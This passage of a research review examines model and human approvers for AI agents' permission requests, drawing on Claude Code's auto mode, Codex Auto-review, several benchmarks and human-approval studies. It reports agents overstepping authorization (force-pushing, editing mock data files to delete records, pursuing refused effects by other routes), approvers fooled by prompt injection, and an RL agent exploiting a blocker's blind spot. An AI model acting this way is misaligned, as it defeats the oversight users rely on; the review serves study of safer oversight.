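The fixed rules remove only part of the model's inconsistency. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 queries 20 times. The five answers stayed the same in all 20 runs for only 6% of the queries. The final verdict stayed the same for 42%, because different answers often lead to the same verdict. When the same model gave a verdict directly, that verdict stayed the same for 32%.

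The hybrid also refused legitimate work less often. In a matched comparison on security benchmarks, agents built on Qwen3-235B completed 29.25% of their tasks under the hybrid and 12.75% under the direct judge, with almost no successful attacks under either. The gap was smaller with MiniMax-M2.7, at 45.66% against 41.96%.

Ma and colleagues point out that the rules cannot check whether the model's answers are correct. The design also creates a problem for permission requests, because the question about clarity uses only the user's original request and the system treats all tool results as untrusted. If the user's "yes, the server too" arrived as a tool result, the goal would still count as ambiguous, and rule 5 would deny the deletion again. An environment using this design would have to add the user's answer to the trusted request.

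### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic and OpenAI both built their model approvers for deployment. Neither company's account describes using one to answer requests during training, so applying their results to training is again an inference.

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, auto mode sorts each action into one of three tiers. The first covers tools that only read or search, and anything the user's narrow rules allow. These actions run immediately. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which also run without review because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

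The classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. The first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no, without reasoning. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

The prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or changing shared resources. Under its strict standard for consent, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

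Anthropic leaves both the agent's prose and its tool results out of the classifier's input, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In Anthropic's tests, adding the prose and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent exceeds its authorization while trying to help. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested. A drawback of leaving out tool results is that the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a job in a list or made it up when the agent cancels one that the user never named.

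Anthropic measured false refusals on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders:

| | Acceptable real calls refused | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release those but can't catch any that the first missed. It cuts refusals from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 acceptable calls. It also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped, which raises the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

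In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The user was talking about the same pull request but had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier took approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

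An approver has to judge how dangerous each action is and whether the user authorized it. A classifier can be good at judging danger and still approve requests on weak evidence of authorization. An agent trained against it could learn that a loosely related remark from the user counts as authorization.

The 52 real cases give only a rough estimate of the classifier's true miss rate. The 17% rate represents about nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads, so the miss rate would probably be higher on new cases. The sample also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, because every case came from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

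The false refusal rate is based on far more data, but what an agent would learn from refusals depends on how often it attempts something dangerous. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 calls, the full pipeline would refuse about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 acceptable ones, so five refusals in six would be mistakes. If one call in ten were dangerous, as might happen early in training, the pipeline would refuse about 830 dangerous calls and 36 acceptable ones in the same number of calls, and nearly every refusal would be right.

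Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on harder cases, in which authorized and unauthorized targets closely resemble each other. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorized actions. More than a third of all actions were file edits in the second tier, which the classifier never reviews. Among the actions it did review, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and refused 31.9% of the authorized ones. In the branch tasks, where every action reached the classifier, it allowed 17 of 22 unauthorized actions, even though Anthropic gives a branch deletion as an example of a blocked action.

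Ji and colleagues stress that these figures do not contradict the 17%, because the two tests sample very different actions. The standards also differ. Anthropic tells the classifier that "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them, while under the oracle's standard such a request authorizes every matching target. Some of the 31.9% may therefore be refusals that Anthropic intended, but this difference cannot explain the missed actions.

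When the agent in these tests could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the project file where the mock environment listed them. The same could happen in many other training environments, because they also keep their mock data in ordinary files. An approver that reviews only shell commands would not see such an edit.

Auto mode has changed since March. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and also reads the project's standing instructions to the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives information on whether any exists. To consent, the user must now name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" does not count as consent unless the user also names the branch. When the tool runs without an interface, reaching the limit on refusals no longer ends the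 run. The action stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

Anthropic's August announcement reports that the miss rate on dangerous actions devised by an outside firm fell from 12% to 7% after changes of this kind. The test does not separate errors about consent from other errors. The announcement also compares auto mode with 1,053 human testers.

Researchers elsewhere would struggle to use auto mode as a training approver. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defenses, reports that it had to be tested inside Claude Code because it is not available separately and its source is unreleased. In that test, auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make the call appeared in the user's message instead of the system prompt. In training, a user simulator would write those messages, so a carelessly worded message could authorize almost anything.

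### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review covers a narrower set of actions. In this system, a second agent answers Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. They separated the roles because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a boundary as another obstacle.

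The reviewer weighs the likely harm against what the user has authorized, so it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. OpenAI says the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. Unlike in auto mode, where a classifier screens every command, the agent under review makes an explicit request, which makes this setup more similar to permission requests in training.

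Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. They went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

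They also ran the reviewer on requests that users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were right to approve every request, the false refusal rate was 0.9%. But people sometimes approve requests without reading them closely, as Trębacz and colleagues note, so some of the refusals may have been correct. This test also doesn't measure the catch rate, since an approver that said yes to everything would score 100%.

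The evidence on misses comes from synthetic cases, because dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions, which included transferring data unintentionally, weakening security and making irreversible changes. Comparing this with auto mode's 83% on real overeager actions means little, because the two companies used different cases and a synthetic case may state the user's wishes more clearly than a real session does. Trębacz and colleagues do not give the number of cases, so the uncertainty in the 90.3% figure is unknown.

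Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests happen inside the sandbox and would never have reached Auto-review. Training sandboxes usually contain everything, including the mock server, so developers would have to draw an artificial boundary inside the sandbox for Auto-review to receive any requests. They could try this, since OpenAI has released the code.

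Red-teamers have misled both companies' approvers into allowing actions they should have blocked. An agent in training makes so many attempts that it could find similar weaknesses by chance.

### One operation under four authorizations

An approver can score well on most tests by learning which kinds of action are dangerous. If every deletion in a test is unauthorized, for example, an approver can judge them all correctly by refusing every deletion. Jing and colleagues designed their AuthorizationPairs benchmark to prevent this. Each of its 50 scenarios places the same operation in four contexts, two that authorize it and two that do not, so an approver that always says yes or always says no is right exactly half the time. In one scenario, an employee wants to refund a customer $75. The refund is authorized under an active delegation that allows refunds of up to $100, but not after the company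 has revoked that delegation.

Three annotators with security experience independently labeled all 200 contexts, and all three agreed on 186. Jing and colleagues kept 40 scenarios for the test, which gave them 80 authorized and 80 forbidden cases. They ran eight approvers on these cases. Each operation ran in a local environment if the approver approved it, and did not run if the approver gave any other output.

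| Approver | Forbidden operations carried out (of 80) | Authorized operations carried out (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

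Two approvers made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard approved nearly everything because it screens for unsafe content, which doesn't include unauthorized refunds. A developer who used a general safety filter as the approver during training would have the same problem.

The perfect scores show that a model can follow authorization when it is given a policy and the relevant evidence, but Auto mode's misses on consent occurred when the only evidence was a phrase like "Clean up the PR". Training environments that state every grant in full would therefore make model approvers look more reliable than they are with real instructions.

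The ranking of models can change between tests even when the evidence is complete. On 1,215 of the requests labeled by policy engines, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time. Safeguard, which had matched it in the first test, wrongly refused 174 of the 767 authorized requests, and Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden ones.

Adding a second approver does not reliably help. Qwen3.5-27B alone approved only one forbidden request. When Jing and colleagues also required Safeguard's approval, the pair refused that request, but it also refused 171 requests that Qwen3.5-27B had correctly approved. An agent trained with this pair would therefore face far more unjustified refusals.

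Some apparent refusals were formatting errors. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed, structured answer, none of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead, but the model had refused only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases its output was malformed, and the software blocked the operation by default. Malformed output also blocked 67 of the authorized operations. Forcing the output into a valid format made every answer usable and raised the number of authorized operations carried out from 10 to 71, still with no forbidden ones. A training environment that recorded malformed answers as refusals would penalize the agent for the approver's formatting errors.

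Repeated runs also gave different results. Jing and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same 160 cases three times with random sampling on, asking only for a decision. It approved 3, 0 and 14 forbidden operations, and 57, 41 and 71 authorized ones. In group-based training, two rollouts could submit identical requests and receive opposite answers, and the update would reinforce one and discourage the other even though the requests were the same. Storing the first answer and reusing it for identical requests would prevent this, but if that answer was wrong, every rollout that made the request would receive it, and the model would be trained on the same mistake each time.

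## How human approvers decide, and what sampling them costs

A user's answer to a permission request is explicit, so nobody has to infer authorization from a phrase like "clean up old branches". This helps only if the user reads the request and understands what the action would do. Evidence on whether people do so comes from deployed coding tools and from experiments with approval prompts. The experiments that use a person's decisions in reinforcement learning are older and involve simple games.

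### Approval rates in deployed tools

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; in March it had reported 93%. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence for this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful person would still approve 99.9% of commands. The comparison with plans is also weak evidence, since a user can reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. Measuring how many dangerous requests people catch requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

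Many users have also stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A log of approval decisions therefore leaves out many of the users and commands a developer would want to learn about.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the software approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so these counts do not measure how often approval works.

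Developers say they weigh these decisions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said that whether they approved an action depended on its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. How closely they checked depended on time pressure and their trust in the agent. The same person might therefore approve a branch deletion when busy but refuse it when they have more time to check.

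### The study with 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Each worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through the session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

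Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. The published totals determine the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so they were little help with the ones it missed. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion about that, though.

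The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the timing of the planted command at random.

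There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose own files were at risk. The announcement gives no false refusal rate for them either, which matters because an approver that refuses everything would catch every dangerous command.

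The planted commands also favored the classifier because they were clearly dangerous, so an approver could catch them without working out what the user had authorized. Auto mode did far worse in the tests by Ji and colleagues, where authorized and unauthorized targets looked alike. The study with planted commands is good evidence that people miss obvious danger in a stream of routine prompts, but little evidence of how well they judge authorization.

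Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, as judged by a model. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also acknowledged in March that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully.

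### People outside the software industry

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and seven that went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

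Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher catch rate, though neither study separates their effects. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. The session was short. More than a third of the requests went beyond the task, so participants had frequent reminders that refusing was sometimes right.

Some approvals in Yan's study were also arguably not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. A traveler might welcome the call, and saying yes authorizes it. Yan still counts that yes as a failure to block overreach, because the original task didn't require the call. An oracle approver with a hidden list would apply the same standard, so in training it would refuse requests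 that most people would happily approve.

Asking people to decide in advance did not make them stricter. Another 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When they were later prompted about actions beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199, or 67%, compared with 40% among the participants who decided on every action. The participants who set rules saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask", so the comparison doesn't establish that writing rules made anyone more permissive. The result does show that an "ask" rule gives little protection if the person usually says yes.

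### What the prompt shows

Part of the problem is that a prompt may omit what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note and fills a file named `report.csv` with raw invoice rows. It then asks for approval to send the auditor this file. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to use the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

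To test how much the prompt matters, Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Safe requests approved (of 120) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 | 110 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 52 | 108 | 23.4 s |
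| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of events in time order | 39 | 105 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as in the row above, organized around the consequence | 29 | 103 | 33.2 s |

The last version quoted the user's restriction and described what the action would do, given everything that had already happened. For the invoices, it included the facts that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and that the auditor would receive it. It did not label the action a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the action's effect with the restriction.

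Unsafe approvals fell by 37 from the first prompt to the last. Replacing the short description with the full log, which added information, accounts for 27 of these. The other ten are the difference between the log and the consequence-oriented prompt, which contained the same facts. That difference is inconclusive. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points in favor of the consequence-oriented prompt, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in its favor to 3.8 points against it.

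People with more information also refused more safe requests. The false refusal rate rose from 8.3% with the short description to 14.2% with the consequence-oriented prompt. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 requests under each of the two fullest prompts. The exact rates would probably not carry over to a deployed tool, because each prompt was tested with 20 people, Hossain and colleagues had not registered the analysis in advance, and unsafe requests were far more common than in normal use.

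Still, a person's decision depends partly on the prompt. Volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests with the first prompt and 76% with the last. A developer collecting decisions for training should save exactly what each person saw. In the branch example, a person who sees only `git push origin --delete` may answer differently from one who also sees the user's words and the date of the last commit on each branch.

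### How scrutiny changes with experience

Reviewers also seem to become more lenient as they see more of an agent's work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by coding agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

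Approvals may instead have risen because the agents' code got better. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and the companies updated their agents during the period. However, a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and the size of the pull requests stayed about the same. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell. Workload may also have contributed, since the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Fatigue could set in sooner with permission prompts than with pull requests, which reviewers see after the work is done and have time to read. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts.

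Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones. Some users have apparently stopped approving each step and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. A dataset built only from answers to permission prompts would miss the judgments they express by interrupting.

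### What live answers would cost

Human decisions can enter training in three ways. People can answer every request live, answer a sample while a program handles the rest, or supply decisions that developers use to fit a model.

Live answers are expensive. Suppose a training run has 200 updates, each with 64 tasks and eight rollouts per task, and each rollout makes two permission requests:

$$200 \times 64 \times 8 \times 2 = 204{,}800 \text{ requests}$$

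At 20 seconds each, answering them takes about 1,140 hours, or more than six months of full-time work for one person. The total depends heavily on how carefully people read:

| Time per request | Where the figure comes from | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s | Average for Yan's participants | 450 |
| 16.3 s | Median with the short description | 930 |
| 20 s | The assumption above | 1,140 |
| 33.2 s | Median with the consequence-oriented prompt | 1,890 |
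| 38.6 s | Median with the full log | 2,200 |

The two prompts with the fewest unsafe approvals took at least twice as long to answer as the short description. A developer on a fixed budget can therefore buy many poorly informed decisions or about half as many better ones.

Waiting for human answers would also slow training. Each update needs 1,024 answers, which would take one person 5.7 hours. A team of 20 could finish in about 17 minutes if the requests arrived evenly, but the sandboxes would be idle for much of that time in each of the 200 updates.

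Fatigue makes the problem worse. The testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after the fiftieth request, which an approver spending 20 seconds on each would reach in 17 minutes. A full working day at that pace would contain 1,440 requests. Limiting each sitting to 50 requests would take 4,096 sittings, and nobody has shown how long a break people need before their attention recovers.

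If all eight rollouts of a task made the same two requests, reusing answers would leave people only 25,600 requests to answer, which would take 142 hours. In practice, the requests would differ in scope and wording, and a small difference such as one extra branch can change the right answer. The software could safely reuse an answer only when the command, its target and the relevant history all match.

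### Answering a sample of requests

A developer could instead send people 2% of the requests and let a simulated approver answer the rest. People would then make 4,096 decisions, or about 23 hours of work. If the 2% were chosen at random, the developer could estimate how often the simulated approver and the people disagree overall.

A random sample is much less useful for rare mistakes. If one request in 1,000 should be refused, the 4,096 would include only about four such requests. Even if people judged all four correctly, the developer could learn almost nothing from them about the program's catch rate. Planting known bad requests would give more cases, but it would also make bad requests more common than in real use, which may make people more alert.

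The other option is to choose the requests where the program is least certain for human review. This leaves out any mistake that the program makes with confidence. For example, it may wrongly treat "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the server's history without being uncertain at all. Combining the two methods would catch some of these mistakes. People would spend most of their hours on uncertain requests and the remainder on a random sample of the others.

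Training compares rollouts of the same task, which also limits how developers can sample human approvers. If a person answers the requests in one rollout and a program answers those in the other seven, a difference in reward may come from the approver instead of the agent's actions. Developers could avoid this by giving every rollout of a task the same approver, or by using people's answers only to correct the program between updates.

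### Imitating a human blocker

The idea of replacing a person with a model of that person's decisions goes back at least to Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn without ever causing a catastrophe, even at the start of training. A person watched the agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked any catastrophic move before it happened. The software replaced each blocked move with a safe one and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

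This was a silent block with a penalty, since the agent had no way to ask for permission. The person also saw every move the agent made, whereas an approver who answers permission requests sees only the actions the agent asks about. A model fitted to those answers therefore has no examples of what the agent does without asking.

The researchers defined a simple catastrophe for two of the games. In Pong, for example, it was the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong classifier also worked on other agents, including one that had been rewarded in earlier training for entering the forbidden zone.

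In the third game, Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level. An early version of the classifier worked well until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it, because dying at the right moment let it replay part of the level and collect more points. The classifier had probably been trained on too few examples from that part of the screen to detect the danger.

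Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the person's labels for 20,000 frames. After retraining, the agent's death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. With no oversight, the rate was 0.005. A few wrong labels had apparently left a gap that the agent could exploit. Permission logs are likely to contain many more errors, because people answer permission requests while trying to get something else done.

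Their formula for the human time needed also applies to permission requests:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, collecting 120 catastrophic examples would have taken about 110 days.

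Current agents are more like the second case. If one request in 1,000 should be refused, a person takes 20 seconds to judge each request, and the model again needs 120 examples of refusals, the labeling would take 667 hours. The model could need fewer examples, because a language model has already learned a lot about deleting files, or more, because unauthorized actions are much more varied than a forbidden strip of screen.

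Saunders and colleagues suggest reducing $\rho$ by having an agent seek out catastrophes while the person is watching. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar, but then the program that decides when to call must never overlook a new kind of danger. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) shows that the choice of agent also affects how accurate a blocker is. In a small navigation game, blockers trained on 500 to 2,000 steps overseen by a person were about 20% more accurate on average when the person had watched an agent with a learned model of its environment than when the agent had no such model.

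### Predicting one person's decisions

Two users can reasonably give different answers to the same permission request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict what a particular person would allow. They asked 205 people to imagine training a future assistant and gave each person 20 questions about sharing personal data with various tools. Participants could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once, or never share.

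A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their background, some of their other answers, and the choices of people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time. Of the 7,563 decisions in the data, 5,244 were approvals, so always predicting approval would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests the person would have refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those the person would have granted.

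The model predicted a person's decisions much more accurately when it knew their earlier ones. Without them, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting "yes", although it did identify most of the refusals. With the person's answers to one to four earlier questions, accuracy rose to 77.7%. It still varied between people, from 100% for about one participant in eight to an average of 69.7% for the least predictable fifth.

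These results probably overstate how well the method would work on permission requests in general. The test included only "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up less than half of all answers. It excluded the cases in which participants wanted to decide again next time, which are presumably harder. The study also covered sharing data in imagined situations, and whether someone would share a passport number is weak evidence of whether they would let an agent delete a colleague's branch.

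When the model handled only the quarter of decisions it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%. If it handled the same share of requests in the training run above, people would still have to answer about 152,000, which would take roughly 840 hours.

A model that predicts people accurately can also copy their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A simulated approver fitted to such decisions would learn to approve requests that look necessary, and an agent trained against it could earn more reward by making its requests look necessary.

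A simulated approver trained on logs from deployed tools would be even more lenient. Suppose a log contains 10,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, and that users approve 97% of all prompts and catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%. The log would show eight or nine of the ten dangerous commands as approved. A model that approved everything would match 97% of the log, and even a model that matched it perfectly would let most of the dangerous commands through.

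Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A model fitted to a log that records only "no" cannot learn this distinction.

Developers could pay people to label requests separately, without time pressure and with the full history in view. This should give better labels, but the resulting approver would be stricter than the same people are in the middle of their own work. It would suit an environment for teaching an agent what it is authorized to do. Developers would need the lenient model fitted to the logs to find out what happens when the agent's requests reach a tired user.

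## What agents do after approval or refusal

Even a well-judged answer to a permission request achieves nothing if the agent ignores it. Suppose the approver in the branch example lets the agent delete `login-fix` and `old-api` from the server but refuses to let it delete `search-v1`. Four outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | What it looks like in the branch example |
|---|---|
| The agent does the approved action | It deletes `login-fix` and `old-api` and leaves every other branch alone. |
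| The agent fails to do it | It deletes only `login-fix`, or asks again about a branch the approver has already approved. |
| The agent exceeds the scope | It also deletes a fourth stale branch that it never asked about. |
| The agent pursues the refused effect by another route | It deletes `search-v1` through the server's web interface. |

One rollout can contain several of these behaviors. An agent could delete both approved branches and then remove `search-v1` by another route, so a checker has to look at each branch separately.

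An agent can also exceed the scope of an approval long after the task is over. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, calls it "overextension" when an agent carries access or authority from one task into later ones without new permission. An example would be an agent that cleaned the server again a month later, relying on the old approval.

Most of the evidence on what agents do after approval or refusal comes from tests of finished models. Two studies used feedback to change how agents behave, but neither aimed to train them to request permission.

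### The same action, approved and refused

A test has to cover both approval and refusal, because an agent that never acts respects every refusal and one that always acts completes every approved action. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 100 cases from τ-bench's online store, in which an agent proposes a change such as cancelling an order or correcting an address. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with the customer approving the change and once rejecting it.

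Some answers were harder to obey than others. Sometimes the customer approved only some of the items, withdrew an earlier approval, or answered several turns before the agent could act. Deng and colleagues checked the store's records instead of relying on the agent's account. If an approved change was missing, they made it on a copy of the store to confirm that it had been possible.

| Model | Approved cases completed (of 100) | Cases with a refused effect (of 100) |
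|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 0 |

The check was for the effect rather than a particular command, so a workaround would also have counted as a failure. However, a store with a fixed set of tools offers few workarounds, so the test is weaker evidence about agents that can run any command.

Zero failures in 100 runs does not mean that the true failure rate is zero. Deng and colleagues give an upper bound of 3.7% for each model, which is the top of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion. With no failures in $n$ runs, it is

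$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{100 + 1.96^2} \approx 0.037$$

A model that carried out 3.7% of refused actions would have about a 2% chance of showing no failures in 100 independent cases. The result makes frequent disobedience unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a model that ignores one refusal in 30. The cases were also chosen for their difficulty and share 50 customers, so the 3.7% bound is not an estimate of how often agents in use ignore refusals.

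Deng and colleagues found no disobedience in other runs either. They added pressure to some cases, for example by making a shipment urgent or leaving an earlier, broader consent in the conversation. Under pressure, the three models respected all 72 refusals and completed the action in all 72 matching cases with approval. GPT-6.1-Sol also respected all 300 refusals in repeated runs of 20 tasks.

All the failures followed approvals. In five of the seven unfinished cases, the agent asked the customer again about something they had already approved. One of these agents was arguably right to ask, since it had found a price difference to disclose. In the other two cases, one agent confused two kinds of address and the other lost track of an exchange approved earlier. Asking again is much less harmful than ignoring a refusal, but it adds to approval fatigue.

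Deng and colleagues then tested whether the wording of the approval mattered, using 3,300 runs in which the customer always approved. The agents completed 3,232 (97.9%). On the 30 tasks used for every wording, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 142 of 150 runs with the original wording and all 150 when the approval restated the exact action and its scope. It completed 138 when the approval was a more emphatic yes without that restatement. Claude Haiku 5.5 did better with the emphatic yes, completing all 150 runs, than with the restatement, where it completed 144.

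All three models completed every run with only one version, the original wording plus a ledger of what the customer had approved and what the agent had done. This is promising because losing track of unfinished work was one of the observed problems. But GPT-6.1-Sol's improvement was not statistically significant, and these runs don't measure what agents do after a refusal.

### When the software loses the answer

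A model can do exactly what the approver decided and still produce the wrong result, because the software around it has to carry out the decision. Deng and colleagues kept the agents' proposed actions fixed and tested several systems for running agents. They found failures in both directions:

- **CrewAI** recorded approvals but did not always resume the approved step after a pause. Of 672 approved actions, 336 never ran. All 672 refusals held.
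- **Google's Agent Development Kit** carried out only one of two approved cancellations when both approvals arrived in a single combined reply. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately.
- **Agno** let a money transfer go ahead after the condition for it had lapsed. The user had approved the transfer only if a reserve remained in the account, and another payment used up the reserve first. The transfer still ran in all four of these tests.
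- **n8n**, a tool for building automated workflows, runs whatever steps its users connect. In four of 59 comparable public workflows, the protected action went ahead after a rejection. Three of the four never checked which answer the person had given.

Deng and colleagues picked cases likely to expose problems and repeated many of them, so these counts don't show how common the faults are in practice.

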